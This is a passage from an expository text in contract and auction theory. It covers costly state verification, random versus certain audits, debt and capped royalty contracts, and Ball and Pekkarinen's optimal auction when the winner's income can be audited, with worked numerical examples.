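The richest agent, with wealth 100, is always the hardest to deter. This gives α(y) = (70 − y)/(100 − y) for y below 70, and β(y) = (100 − y)/200. The two are equal at a wealth of about 63.2.

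| Wealth | Audit probability | Payment without an audit | Payment after an audit | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 40% | 50 | 37.5 | 45 |
| 60 | 25% | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| 70 | 15% | 64.7 | 0 | 55 |
| 80 | 10% | 66.7 | 0 | 60 |
| 100 | 0% | 70 | no audit | 70 |

An agent who has 50 pays it all to the principal, who audits with probability 0.4. If an audit confirms the report, the agent gets 12.5 back. Without an audit, the agent gets nothing back, so the average payment is 45. An agent who has 100 but reports 50 would lose 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 on average, the same as by reporting honestly. If the principal instead returned 5 to everyone who paid 50, audited or not, 45 per cent of them would have to be audited to deter the same lie.

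At a wealth of 70, the principal already returns everything after an audit and also returns about 5.3 without one. An honest agent is therefore better off when audited. The audit costs the principal money and gains it nothing, so the plan works only if the principal can commit to auditing reports that it expects to be true.

Under the random scheme, the principal collects 55 per agent on average and audits about 19.9 per cent of agents. A debt contract that collects the same amount has a face value of about 57.6, and the principal must audit every agent who has less than that, about 29.3 per cent of them. If an audit costs 10, the principal spends 2.93 per agent on audits under the debt contract, compared with 1.99 under the random scheme.

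Under the debt contract, the principal has to audit with certainty because agents with 57.6 or less give up everything even when they are honest, so it can't threaten them with any further loss. Deterring richer agents takes far fewer audits. An agent with 100 who pretends to have 50 would lose all 100 if audited, compared with 57.6 for honesty, and an audit probability of about 15 per cent would be enough to deter it. Under the random scheme, an agent with 57.6 keeps 8.8 on average, so it has something to lose and the principal no longer has to audit with certainty. The principal recovers the money by charging agents with more than about 75 more than they would pay under the debt contract.

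This comparison depends on adding up payments across agents. Kattwinkel and Preusser show that among schemes without random audits, only debt is efficient. No other scheme can take at least as much from every type as debt does while saving on audits. The random scheme takes less from the poor and more from the rich, which makes it cheaper for a principal who cares only about the total. Their result doesn't depend on how wealth is distributed, so it can't show which efficient scheme is most profitable in a particular population. The straight-line schedule used here is better than debt, but another schedule may be better still.

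Random audits also help the borrower in the earlier loan example. If the lender takes about 67 per cent of income on average and audits according to the same formulas, it still has 0.3 left after audit costs. It audits about 36 per cent of the time instead of 44 per cent, and the borrower keeps 0.164 instead of 0.156. Audit spending falls by about a fifth, but the borrower gains only about five per cent. A borrower might well give up such a small gain for a contract that is easier to understand.

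The principal could audit even less if it could use its own money. If it can add 50 to the refund in the tax example, an agent with 70 who passes an audit gets back its 70 plus another 50, and the audit probability at that wealth falls from 15 to 10 per cent. Even unlimited prizes would only lower the average audit probability to about 15.3 per cent. Below a wealth of 70, the principal still has to audit with probability α, which doesn't depend on its funds. A prize makes honesty more attractive to the agent who receives it, but it takes nothing more from a richer agent who lies and escapes an audit.

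In practice, the agent can often help prove its wealth. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *The Division of Surplus and the Burden of Proof*, let both sides exert effort to find conclusive evidence. The principal must then reward the agent both for revealing its wealth and for helping to prove it. The principal again uses up its instruments in a fixed order, which now divides the range of wealth into five intervals. The principal's effort always falls as wealth rises, as in the simpler model. The agent's effort falls at first, then alternately rises and falls from one interval to the next.

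### Agents who dislike risk

The scheme in the table exposes poorer agents to a lot of risk. Someone with 60 either loses all of it or keeps 40, depending on a random draw. Risk-neutral agents don't mind this, but most taxpayers and policyholders would, and one might expect a principal that takes this into account to drop the rebates.

In Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png's 1989 model, as summarised by Attar and Campioni, a risk-averse agent has one of several possible incomes and reports it to a risk-neutral principal. For each report, the principal chooses a payment, an audit probability, and a further payment or reward after an audit. The aim is to make the agent as well off as possible while the principal receives a required average amount. Mookherjee and Png showed that the principal should never audit any report with certainty, as long as the agent has something left to consume at every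 income. When an audit finds a report true, the principal pays the agent a reward. The principal doesn't audit the reports that lead to the highest payment, and it audits all other reports with some probability, which is lower when the payment is higher.

Auditing with certainty is wasteful here for the same reason as in Townsend's example. If an audit is certain, a liar ends up with nothing while an honest agent has something left, so the principal can lower the audit probability slightly without tempting anyone to lie.

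The reward is more surprising, because it makes the honest agent's consumption depend on whether an audit happens. But a small reward creates very little risk. Suppose an agent's satisfaction is the square root of what it consumes. An agent with an income of 50 pays 14 and keeps 36, and the principal audits half of such reports. Now let the principal charge 15 without an audit and 13 after an audit that confirms the report. The honest agent keeps either 35 or 37, and its average satisfaction falls from 6 to about 5.9994. An agent with an income of 100 who pretends to have 50 consumes only if there is no audit, and in that case it now pays 15 instead of 14. Its average satisfaction from lying falls by about 0.027, more than forty times as much. The principal can use this difference to audit less often, and spend part of the saving on compensating the honest agent for the small risk.

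Insurance contracts with random audits can also leave an honest policyholder better off when audited, like the taxpayer who gets a rebate. Fagart and Picard (1999), in *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing*, study policyholders whose aversion to a given gamble doesn't depend on their wealth. The insurer pays nothing for damage below a threshold. Above it, if the insurer has verified the claim, it pays the damage minus a fixed deductible. If it pays without verifying the claim, it subtracts an additional deductible, which shrinks towards zero as the damage becomes very large.

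### Why lenders still use debt

Random audits are fairly common outside lending. Townsend mentions bank examinations at unpredictable times, companies' checks on their own divisions, and tax audits. But if random audits are cheaper, the original explanation of debt is incomplete. Duncan and Nolan write in *Disputes, Debt and Equity* that earlier work defended debt by assuming that lenders either can't commit to an audit plan or can't randomise. In their own model, an audit costs money and reveals only part of the project's return, and they find that debt is optimal even without those restrictions. The savings calculated above, by contrast, depend on audits always being accurate.

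Robert Innes found in 1993 that the case for debt is stronger if the firm knows more than the lender when it borrows, provided that audits cost enough. A firm with a good project expects to default rarely, so a contract that takes everything after a default costs it less than it costs a firm with a bad project. Attar and Campioni describe Innes's work as an early attempt to add such prior knowledge to the model.

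## The optimal auction when the winner's income can be audited

Like Innes's borrower, a bidder for a licence knows something about the business before he signs, his type θ, but he also has rivals. After the sale, the winner alone sees the realised income π. Ball and Pekkarinen find the auction that earns the seller the most after audit costs. The winner pays some cash upfront and later a *royalty*, a share of his income up to a fixed maximum, the royalty cap. The seller audits him only if he claims to owe less than the cap.

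The motivating example is a 2017 contract in which Cardiva Medical agreed to buy assets from a medical device developer. Cardiva would pay $100,000 at closing and then royalties of 5 per cent of net sales, capped at $7.5 million. It had to report its sales every quarter, and the seller could have an independent accountant check them.

### Two reports and two ways to lie

The seller commits to all the rules in advance. The auction then runs through eight stages:

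1. Each bidder learns his type.
2. Each bidder reports a type to the seller.
3. The seller gives the asset to one bidder or keeps it, and collects upfront payments.
4. The asset earns its income, which only the winner sees.
5. The winner reports an income.
6. The seller charges a royalty that depends on the reports.
7. The seller audits the winner with a probability that depends on the reports.
8. If she audits, she learns the true income and charges a penalty that can depend on it.

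The information each payment can depend on matters, but the timing doesn't, so the seller could collect all the payments at the end. Only the penalty can depend on the true income. The earlier cap on penalties applies to it, so for each extra dollar an audit finds, the penalty can rise by at most ϕ dollars, and it can't fall.

Since a bidder makes two reports, the seller has two truth-telling constraints. One concerns income. A winner who stated his type honestly, earned π and reports π′ is left with

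π − r(π′) − a(π′) p(π′, π)

before subtracting his upfront payment, where r is the royalty, a the probability of an audit and p the penalty. Reporting π′ = π must be his best choice whatever he earned. The other constraint concerns the type. No bidder may gain by stating a false type and then reporting his income honestly if he wins.

A bidder might also lie twice, by stating a low type to get the contract meant for that type and then hiding income. Ball and Pekkarinen first solve a simpler problem that ignores some of these double lies, then check that the solution deters those lies too. They also consider a bidder who earns more than his stated type could have. Reporting that income would reveal that he lied about his type, so he reports the nearest income that his stated type could have earned.

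The seller can use only payments to get an honest income report, because the winner already owns the asset when he learns π. Reports are easier to control in earlier models of buyers who learn in two steps, such as a traveller who buys a ticket before knowing how much he will want the trip. In those models the buyer learns his final value before the seller delivers, so the seller can use both delivery and price.

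### How much rent an audit saves

Suppose the winner has reported his type honestly and earned π, and the seller audits a report of π with probability a. If he had earned one dollar more, he could still have reported π. He would have paid the same royalty, and an audit would have raised his penalty by at most ϕ, so he would have kept at least 1 − aϕ of the extra dollar on average. Reporting the extra dollar honestly must leave him at least as much. He therefore keeps all of an extra dollar at incomes the seller never audits, and at least 1 − ϕ of it at incomes she always audits.

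The next step is to see what this means for types. Let G(π|θ) be the probability that a winner of type θ earns π or less, and g(π|θ) the density. A slightly higher type is more likely to earn more than π, and −∂G(π|θ)/∂θ measures how fast this probability rises with the type. Adding it up over all incomes gives exactly 1, because a type is an expected income, so one more dollar of type means one more dollar of income on average. In a cash auction the winner keeps that whole dollar, and his rent grows at the rate q(θ), his chance of winning. With audits, it grows at a rate of at least

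q(θ) ∫ [−∂G(π|θ)/∂θ] (1 − ϕ a(θ, π)) dπ.

Auditing type θ at income π therefore slows the growth of the rent at θ. This lowers the rent of every higher type by up to ϕ[−∂G(π|θ)/∂θ]q(θ), and higher types make up a share 1 − F(θ) of the population. The seller pays for the audit only if the bidder has type θ, wins and earns π, so its expected cost is c g(π|θ) f(θ) q(θ). Dividing the saving by g(π|θ) f(θ) q(θ) gives the rent saved per audit, which is ϕμ(θ, π) with

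μ(θ, π) = [−∂G(π|θ)/∂θ ÷ g(π|θ)] × (1 − F(θ))/f(θ).

Myerson subtracts the factor (1 − F)/f in his virtual value. The term in square brackets is how much income rises when the type rises by one unit and the winner's luck stays the same. If income is θ plus luck, this term equals 1 at every income. In the earlier licence example, where types lie between $0.2 million and $1.2 million, μ is then 1.2 − θ. With ϕ at 0.4, an audit of type 0.5 saves $0.28 million in rent to higher types.

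The seller should audit whenever ϕμ(θ, π) is at least c. The virtual value becomes

ψ(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ) + E[max(ϕμ(θ, π) − c, 0)],

where the expectation is over the incomes that type θ might earn. The last term is never negative, so the seller sells in every case in which she would have sold in a cash auction, and possibly in more. If she audited every winner, the virtual value would be θ − (1 − ϕ)(1 − F(θ))/f(θ) − c. She would recover a share ϕ of the rent and pay for an audit each time.

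So far this is only an upper limit on what the seller can earn. The derivation makes every penalty as steep as the cap allows and considers only small lies about the type. Ball and Pekkarinen complete the proof by describing an auction that reaches the limit and also deters large lies.

### The rules of the optimal auction

Write π*(θ) for the income below which auditing type θ is worth the cost. The rules are as follows.

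- **Allocation:** The bidder with the highest virtual value wins, unless that value is negative, in which case the seller keeps the asset.
- **Royalty:** A winner who reports an income of π′ owes ϕ·min(π′, π*(θ)), so his royalty cap is ϕπ*(θ).
- **Audit:** The seller audits him for certain if π′ is below π*(θ), and otherwise doesn't audit him.
- **Penalty:** If the audit finds π, he pays ϕ·min(π, π*(θ)) − ϕ·min(π′, π*(θ)). This is the royalty he failed to pay, or a refund if he paid too much.
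- **Upfront payment:** The winner pays his expected income after royalties, minus his rent. Losers pay nothing.

For the upfront payment, let z₀ be the lowest type with which the winner would have beaten the same rivals. He pays

t = E[π − r(π) | θ] − ∫ (1 − Φ(z)) dz, with z running from z₀ to θ.

The function Φ is the share of each extra dollar of expected income that royalties take:

Φ(z) = ϕ ∫ [−∂G(π|z)/∂z] dπ, with π running from 0 to π*(z).

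It lies between 0, when type z pays no royalties, and ϕ, when he pays them on all his income. Without royalties, the upfront payment reduces to z₀, the price in Myerson's auction. Averaged over the rivals' types, the rent is

U(θ) = ∫ q(z)(1 − Φ(z)) dz, with z running from the lowest type to θ.

The bidder's rent follows Myerson's formula, except for an added factor of 1 − Φ. In the cash auction, a winning bidder earns one dollar of rent for each dollar by which his type exceeds the lowest winning type, and royalties reduce this to 1 − Φ dollars.

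A bidder does best by telling the truth at both stages, whatever his rivals report. Stronger rivals raise his upfront payment but don't change his royalty cap. An honest winner never pays a penalty. The seller could drop the refunds for overpaid royalties, since nobody has a reason to overpay.

### Three bids compared

Ball and Pekkarinen illustrate the auction with bidders who look alike to the seller. A winner earns π = √(γ + ε), where γ is a signal he sees before bidding and ε is luck. The signal is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and luck between 0 and 1, so types range from about 1.22 to 1.58. An audit costs 0.4, and ϕ is 1, so royalties can take all income below π*.

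In this example μ = (2 − γ)/(2π), so audits save less rent when the signal or the income is high. The seller audits incomes below 1.25 × (2 − γ). The table gives the contracts of three winners when all their rivals have the lowest possible type. The upfront payments, audit probabilities and rents are calculated from Ball and Pekkarinen's formulas.

| Signal γ | Expected income θ | Upfront payment | Royalty cap | Chance of an audit | Expected rent |
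|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.227 | 0.049 | 1.225 | 48% | 0.004 |
| 1.10 | 1.260 | 0.116 | 1.125 | 17% | 0.024 |
| 1.50 | 1.410 | 1.237 | no royalty | 0% | 0.174 |

The winner with a signal of 1.10 pays more than the winner with a signal of 1.02 if income is low, and less if it is high. Their total payments are equal at an income of about 1.19. If the bidder with a signal of 1.10 took the contract meant for 1.02, his rent would fall from 0.024 to 0.020, because he would owe royalties on more of the high incomes he expects. If the bidder with a signal of 1.02 took the contract meant for 1.10, he would make a small loss on average. A winner with a signal above about 1.28 pays a single sum in cash, and the seller never audits him.

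A winner can lose money in this auction, since the participation constraint applies only to his average gain. If the winner with a signal of 1.02 earns less than 1.225, he hands over all of it and doesn't get his upfront payment back. He loses money about six times in ten, so he needs other money to take part. Ball and Pekkarinen accept this, since their cap limits only how steeply payments rise.

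The example illustrates the form of the contracts better than the size of the gain from audits. With a single buyer, the best cash price is 1.219, and every type buys. The optimal contracts with audits raise the seller's expected revenue, after audit costs, to only about 1.220. An audit in this example costs about a third of what the asset earns, so auditing is worthwhile only for the lowest types, and the seller audits about 4 per cent of buyers.

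### Why higher bidders face fewer audits

In the optimal auction, a high bidder has a lower royalty cap than a low bidder, and the seller is less likely to audit him. This is true even though a report of poor income is more suspicious when it comes from a high bidder.

Ball and Pekkarinen explain that the seller audits so that she can charge royalties, since all reports are truthful in equilibrium and there are no liars to catch. Royalties in one type's contract make it less attractive to higher types, so auditing type θ reduces only the rents of types above θ. As θ rises, there are fewer of these types relative to the number of type-θ winners she would have to audit. No type is above the highest, so the seller never audits it, and its virtual value is its expected income.

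The lower cap also helps separate the bidders. A winner keeps all of his income above π*, which is worth more to a bidder who expects a high income. The seller can therefore charge more cash upfront for a lower cap, and only bidders with high types will pay for it. If she lowered the cap without raising the upfront payment, every bidder would claim a high type.

### Why the audits are certain or absent

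A lender can save money by auditing at random, because a borrower caught lying can lose everything he has. In Ball and Pekkarinen's auction, the seller either audits a report for certain or doesn't audit it at all, because penalties are capped.

A winner below π* who hides one dollar of income saves ϕ in royalties. If an audit finds the dollar, the steepest penalty the cap allows takes back the same ϕ. He therefore gains nothing if the audit is certain, but gains 0.1ϕ on average if its probability is 0.9. The seller could remove this gain by lowering the royalty rate to 0.9ϕ. Compared with a certain audit, she would save a tenth of the audit cost and give up a tenth of the rent reduction. If a certain audit is worth its cost, this change loses money, and if it isn't, she should stop auditing that report altogether. In the formula, an audit with probability a contributes a(ϕμ − c), which is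 largest at a = 1 or a = 0.

The case for auditing with certainty therefore depends on the cap applying to each penalty separately. If a contract let the seller charge three times the unpaid royalty, and the winner could pay it, auditing one report in three would deter underreporting equally well at a third of the cost.

The penalty is also only just large enough to deter lying. A winner whose income is below π* and who is sure he will be audited pays the same total whatever income below π* he reports, so he neither gains nor loses by lying. If he thought there was even a small chance that the seller would skip the audit, he would under-report.

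### Which assumptions the result needs

The proof requires two *regularity* conditions. First, the virtual value ψ must rise with the type, as in Myerson's auction. Second, if audits stop being worth their cost as the type or the income increases, they must not become worthwhile again with further increases. Under these conditions, a higher bid brings a better chance of winning and a lower cap, and the seller audits only low incomes.

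Ball and Pekkarinen show that two assumptions are enough for both conditions to hold when income is π = α(γ + ε) and luck, ε, is independent of the signal, γ. The first is that α is increasing and each further unit of signal or luck adds no more income than the last, as with the square root above. The second is that the ratio of the signal's density to the share of higher signals never falls as the signal rises, which is true of the uniform distribution.

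The condition on income excludes the natural case in which a bidder with twice the type earns twice as much whatever his luck, as might happen if the winner's skill multiplies sales in good and bad markets alike. The term in square brackets in μ is then π/θ, so an audit saves more rent when income is high. The seller would most like to audit high incomes, but she can't audit only those, since a winner with a high income would report a low one. The theorem then doesn't apply, unless audits are free or so expensive that she would never use them. The numerical example in DeMarzo and colleagues has proportional incomes. A capped royalty may still do well there, but Ball and Pekkarinen's proof doesn't establish that it is optimal.

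Types must also be independent. If they are not, the seller can generally take the whole gain from trade using schemes like Myerson's side bets, as Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1988. Ball and Pekkarinen's example of independent types is a takeover in which everyone knows what the target company is worth on its own, and each bidder privately knows only what he could add to it. Incomes can still depend on a common shock, such as a recession, that would affect whichever bidder won. With only one possible buyer, the assumption holds automatically.

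The seller can earn as much with inaccurate audits as with perfect ones if the audit's estimate ζ of the winner's income equals the true income on average, and higher incomes lead to higher estimates. She charges a penalty of ϕ(ζ − π′), where π′ is the income the winner reported, and this equals the unpaid royalty on average. If the royalty rate ϕ is one half and a winner honestly reports 1.0, he pays 0.05 when the estimate is 1.1 and gets 0.05 back when it is 0.9. The seller can't earn more than with perfect audits, because a penalty that obeys the cap for every estimate also obeys it on average.

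This result relies on the refunds, because without them an honest winner would overpay on average. It also relies on risk neutrality, because each audit is a gamble for an honest winner. The result does not cover audits that systematically miss income. If auditors find only 80 per cent of income on average, the average penalty can rise by at most 0.8ϕ for each extra dollar earned, which has the same effect as a lower ϕ.

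### Why securities auctions favour the opposite contract

In Ball and Pekkarinen's auction, the winner's payment rises with his income and then levels off. When everyone can see the income, the best contract can have the opposite shape. DeMarzo and colleagues find that the seller does best with a *call option*, which pays her any income above a threshold and nothing if income falls short of it. Bidders compete by offering lower thresholds.

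In their numerical example, two bidders compete for a project that needs an investment of 100. The project's net value to each bidder is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 110. A seller who could see these values would collect 80 on average. A seller who can't see them collects 50 in a cash auction, about 50.1 if the bids are debt, 58.65 if they are shares of the income, and about 74.5 if they are call options. A royalty with ϕ equal to 1 and a cap has the same form as debt, so in this example the contract that is optimal with costly audits raises barely more than cash.

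Call options work well because the seller collects most when income is high, which is more likely when the winner has a high type. In a second-price auction, the winner pays on the terms of the next-highest bid. Under a call option, a strong winner pays much more on those terms than the weaker bidder who offered them would have paid, so the winner keeps less rent. Under debt, the seller would collect nearly the same amount from either bidder.

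If only the winner sees the income, a call option is expensive to enforce. The winner would report an income below the threshold and pay nothing, so the seller would have to audit every report that didn't lead to the largest possible payment, which means auditing almost every winner. With a capped royalty, she doesn't have to audit a winner who pays the cap.

Ball and Pekkarinen attribute the difference to what stops the seller from taking the whole gain. In their model with ϕ equal to 1, she could take it all by auditing every time, so the main obstacle is the cost of auditing. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the winner has to invest in the project. To take exactly the net gain, the seller would have to compensate him whenever the income fell short of his investment, but the model doesn't allow her to pay him.

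The same call option appears in a model with one bidder. Figueroa and Inostroza (2026), in *Optimal screening with securities*, study a start-up that needs cash now and sells claims on its future income to an investor who knows more about that income. The start-up does best by selling debt to the investor and keeping any income above the debt's face value, which is a call option. More optimistic investors buy debt with a higher face value.

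In one version of the example, an investor is equally likely to expect an income of 0.5 or 1.5 from the asset, and the actual income can differ from his expectation by up to 0.5 either way. The start-up needs money so badly that it puts no value on later income. If it can sell only shares, its best plan is to ask 1.5 for the whole asset, which brings in 0.75 on average. It does better by also offering the pessimistic investor debt with a face value of 0.5, for which he will pay 0.375. The optimist would value the same debt at 0.5, because he expects an income of at least 1. The start-up must leave him a rent of 0.125, so it charges him 1.375 for the whole asset, and its average revenue rises to 0.875. A 75 per cent share would also be worth 0.375 to the pessimist, but the optimist would value it at 1.125, so he would need a rent of 0.75.

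Figueroa and Inostroza assume that everyone can see the income, and their result depends on the start-up's need for early cash. Ball and Pekkarinen argue that many assets are sold for other reasons. A government auctions oil leases because it can't drill efficiently itself, not because it is short of cash.

A capped royalty in a real contract doesn't prove that audit costs explain the cap. DeMarzo and colleagues also consider informal sales, in which bidders can offer any contract and the seller takes the offer she thinks is worth most. Bidders then offer cash if they have it and debt if they don't, and the seller earns only as much as in the least profitable of the paper's formal auctions. Ball and Pekkarinen's model predicts lower caps where audits cost more, so checking for that pattern would be a better test.

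### Contractors that report their costs

Ball and Pekkarinen note that their analysis also covers a government buying a road or an aircraft, once cost replaces income and cost sharing replaces royalties. The winning contractor knows its expected cost before it bids, and later it alone sees the actual cost. Their rules give each contractor a cost threshold. If it reports a cost at or below the threshold, it gets a fixed payment without an audit. If it reports a higher cost, the government audits it and reimburses a share ϕ of the excess. Contractors that expect low costs get higher thresholds, so they face fewer audits.

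In a 1984 model by David Baron and David Besanko, a regulator can audit the costs of a single supplier. As summarised by West (1992), in *Essays on Asymmetric Information in Government Contracting*, the regulator audits the supplier only if it claims high expected costs, and imposes the largest allowed penalty if the actual cost proves too low for the claim. An honest supplier can therefore be punished if its costs turn out low by luck. West points out that a supplier able to influence its costs would then have a reason to work less hard. In Ball and Pekkarinen's auction, an honest winner never pays a penalty.

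*Costly Verification of Cost Performance and the Competition for Incentive Contracts* (Dunne and Loewenstein, 1995) combines bidding with costly audits. West's dissertation includes a chapter with the same title, written with Loewenstein, that sets out the model in full. The buyer pays the winning bid plus a share s of the amount by which the contractor's cost exceeds the bid. This reduces the rent from low expected costs to 1 − s times what it would be under a fixed price, much as the factor 1 − Φ does in Ball and Pekkarinen's auction. The contractor also has less reason to save money, since it keeps only 1 − s of any saving.

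The buyer in West's chapter can't commit to audits, so some contractors must lie. If all of them were honest, she would have no reason to check their claims, and a contractor with low costs could safely claim high ones. Suppose high and low costs are equally likely and differ by 20, and an audit costs 4. If the buyer's share is 40 per cent or less, she never audits, and every contractor claims high costs. Bidders anticipate this gain and lower their bids by the same amount, so the false claims cost her nothing on average.

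If the buyer's share is 80 per cent, a contractor with low costs lies one time in three. If a liar who is caught loses 16 in future business, the buyer audits half of the high claims. She pays for the audits and for the overcharges they miss, and she no longer recovers this money through competition, because a liar's expected gain only makes up for the risk of getting caught. She therefore does best with a share that is either no higher than the level at which audits begin or well above it.

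Dunne and Loewenstein find that the best share is higher when there are fewer bidders and when the bidders' expected costs vary more. Ball and Pekkarinen's royalty cap, by contrast, doesn't depend on the number of bidders. In their model, the seller can commit to her audits and the winner's effort is left out, so for each type she only has to compare the cost of an audit with the rent it saves.

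## Pricing a licence with and without audits

In the earlier licence example, where the firm's type θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 (in millions of dollars), a seller who takes only cash from a single buyer earns at most 0.36 on average. Now suppose she can audit. The licence earns π = θ + ε, where ε is luck and is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2. An audit costs 0.1, and the penalty sensitivity ϕ is 0.5, so she can take at most half of each extra dollar an audit finds. The licence figures below are calculations from Ball and Pekkarinen's formulas, not examples from their paper.

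### Why two contracts are enough

The optimal design can require a different royalty cap for every type. But Ball and Pekkarinen prove that the seller needs at most two contracts when there is a single buyer and luck adds to the type. One is a lump sum with no royalty or audits. The other is an upfront payment plus an uncapped royalty at the rate ϕ, and the buyer who takes it is always audited.

The cap disappears because, with additive luck, an audit is equally useful at every income. Auditing type θ saves 0.5 × (1.2 − θ) in rent to higher types, so the seller should audit a given type at every income or at none. The saving covers the audit cost of 0.1 for types up to 1.0, so those types pay royalties on everything they earn, and types above 1.0 pay no royalty. The upfront payment must also be the same for every type with the royalty contract, because a firm offered the same royalty at two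 upfront prices would take the cheaper one.

The seller excludes types whose virtual value is negative. For types she audits, the virtual value is θ − 0.5(1.2 − θ) − 0.1, or 1.5θ − 0.7, so she excludes those below 0.467. The two cutoffs, 0.467 and 1.0, determine both prices. A firm of type 0.467 keeps half its income, so the upfront payment that leaves it with nothing is 0.233. A firm of type 1.0 expects to pay 0.5 in royalties and must be indifferent between the contracts, so the lump sum is 0.233 + 0.5 = 0.733.

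For other distributions with additive luck, let θ₀ be the lowest type that buys and θ* the highest type worth auditing. If θ₀ < θ*, the seller offers a choice between a royalty with an upfront payment of (1 − ϕ)θ₀ and a lump sum of (1 − ϕ)θ₀ + ϕθ*. Otherwise, the seller offers only a lump sum of θ₀.

In the example, 27 per cent of firms don't buy, 53 per cent take the royalty and 20 per cent pay the lump sum. A firm of type 0.7 expects to pay 0.233 upfront and 0.35 in royalties, which leaves it 0.117. A firm of type 1.1 keeps 0.367 after paying the lump sum, compared with 0.317 if it took the royalty.

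The spread of luck doesn't change these averages, but it affects which buyers can lose money. The worst-off lump-sum buyer earns at least 0.8 and pays 0.733, so it never makes a loss. A royalty buyer loses money whenever its income is below 0.467, which happens to a firm of type 0.5 about 42 per cent of the time.

### How the audits change the division of the gain

The licence is worth 0.70 on average. The table shows where that amount goes under the best cash price, the two contracts, and a simpler plan that charges every buyer 0.233 plus the royalty and audits them all.

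| One buyer ($ millions, calculated) | Cash price of 0.6 | Two contracts | Audit every buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's revenue after audit costs | 0.360 | 0.413 | 0.403 |
| Audit spending | 0 | 0.053 | 0.073 |
| Buyer's rent | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.134 |
| Lost through no sale | 0.160 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

Audits raise revenue by 0.053, or about 15 per cent, mostly because the seller sells more often. The loss from missed sales falls by 0.071 and the buyer's rent by 0.036, but the audits cost half of the combined 0.107.

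The audited design lets firms with types between 0.467 and 0.6 buy, which they could not do at the cash price of 0.6. Types from 0.6 to 0.733 keep more than they did at that price, and higher types keep less. The seller can profitably serve weak firms because a strong firm that takes their contract must pay half of its larger income.

Offering the lump sum as well as the royalty raises revenue from 0.403 to 0.413. The seller saves 0.020 in audit costs on the top fifth of firms but gives them 0.010 in rent.

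### Changing the audit cost and the penalty limit

With everything else held fixed, a higher audit cost shrinks the range of types who take the royalty from both ends.

| Audit cost | Types who take the royalty | Revenue | Audit spending | Buyer's rent | Lost through no sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.480 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.060 |
| 0.1 | 0.467 to 1.0 | 0.413 | 0.053 | 0.144 | 0.089 |
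| 0.2 | 0.533 to 0.8 | 0.373 | 0.053 | 0.151 | 0.122 |
| 0.3 or more | none | 0.360 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.160 |

The seller stops using audits at a cost of 0.3 because that is half of the cash reserve price of 0.6. When luck is additive and she has no use for the asset, she should use audits only if their cost c is less than ϕ times the best cash reserve. A firm whose type equals the reserve expects to pay ϕ times the reserve in royalties, so if an audit costs more than that, the royalties aren't worth collecting.

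Total audit spending is the same at audit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, because the seller audits half as many firms at the higher cost. At 0.2, the seller earns 0.013 more than in a cash sale and the buyer loses 0.029, so auditing reduces their combined gain, but the seller still audits because she doesn't count the buyer's loss.

The buyer's rent is lower at an audit cost of 0.1 than when audits are free. Free audits lead the seller to serve types down to 0.4, and each additional type she serves raises the rent of the types above it. But on average the buyer does best when audits cost 0.3 or more, so a firm that doesn't yet know its type would prefer to have books that are hard to check.

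A looser limit on penalties can raise revenue more than cheaper audits. If ϕ rises to 1 while c stays at 0.1, revenue rises to 0.605. The buyer then chooses between a royalty contract that takes all of the firm's income, with no upfront payment, and a lump sum of 1.1. Every type buys, the seller spends 0.090 on audits, and the buyer keeps 0.005. If ϕ is 0.25 instead, revenue is 0.366, barely above the cash result. If ϕ is below one sixth, the seller doesn't audit.

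### Adding a second bidder

With two bidders who look alike to the seller, the firm with the higher type wins if its type is at least 0.467. The higher of the rival's type and 0.467 replaces θ₀ in the price formulas. For example, if the rival's type is 0.8, a winner of type 0.9 pays 0.4 upfront plus the 50 per cent royalty, while a winner of type 1.1 pays 0.9 in cash and no royalty.

The seller can get this result from an ordinary ascending auction. She sells the licence with the royalty attached, sets a reserve of 0.233, and lets the winner buy out the royalty for another 0.5. A firm of type 0.9 bids up to 0.45 because it will keep half of its expected income. A firm of type 1.1 plans to buy out the royalty, so it bids up to 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. *Costly auction entry, royalty payments, and the optimality of asymmetric designs* (Bernhardt, Liu and Sogo, 2020) uses a similar second-price auction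 with a fixed royalty rate and no buyout.

With two bidders, the audited auction earns 0.628, compared with 0.576 for the best cash auction. The increase of 0.052 is almost as large as with one buyer, but it is only 9 per cent of revenue instead of 15. Competition already limits the rent that audits could recover, and it makes the winner more likely to have a type above 1.0. With ten bidders, the seller would audit the winner only about one time in nine.

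Finding another bidder may be worth more than building an audit system. Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, prove under standard assumptions that an auction with no reserve and one additional bidder earns more than the best sale without that bidder, provided the additional bidder values the asset at least as much as the seller does. The sellers in their model can't make payments depend on later income, but the comparison still holds for the licence when ϕ is 0.5. Two bidders with no reserve and no audits bring in 0.533, compared with 0.413 from one audited buyer, or 0.480 if audits were free. When ϕ is 1 and c is 0.1, however, one audited buyer brings in 0.605, so the theorem doesn't carry over to sellers who can audit.

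### When the bidders differ

Suppose auditing one bidder costs 0.1 and auditing its rival costs 0.2, perhaps because the rival keeps its accounts abroad. For audited types, the virtual value is 1.5θ − 0.7 for the first bidder and 1.5θ − 0.8 for the rival. If the first bidder's type is 0.70, its virtual value is 0.35, and the rival needs a type of about 0.767 to match it. If the rival's type is 0.75, the seller gives the licence to the first bidder, even though the rival expects to earn more from it.

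This advantage shrinks as types rise. The seller wouldn't audit the rival above 0.8 or either firm above 1.0, so if both types are above 1.0, the higher one wins.

A difference in ϕ has a similar effect. Suppose audits of both firms cost 0.1, but ϕ is 0.5 for one and 0.25 for the other. If the firm with the higher ϕ has a type of 0.70, it beats the other firm as long as that firm's type is below about 0.771. In Ball and Pekkarinen's interpretation, the seller favours firms whose income is harder to manipulate.

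Their general theorem covers other distributions of types and income, provided the regularity conditions hold. A higher audit cost lowers a bidder's virtual value, and a higher ϕ raises it. The income below which the seller audits depends on the two only through c/ϕ, and it falls as this ratio rises. (In each case the effect may also be zero.)

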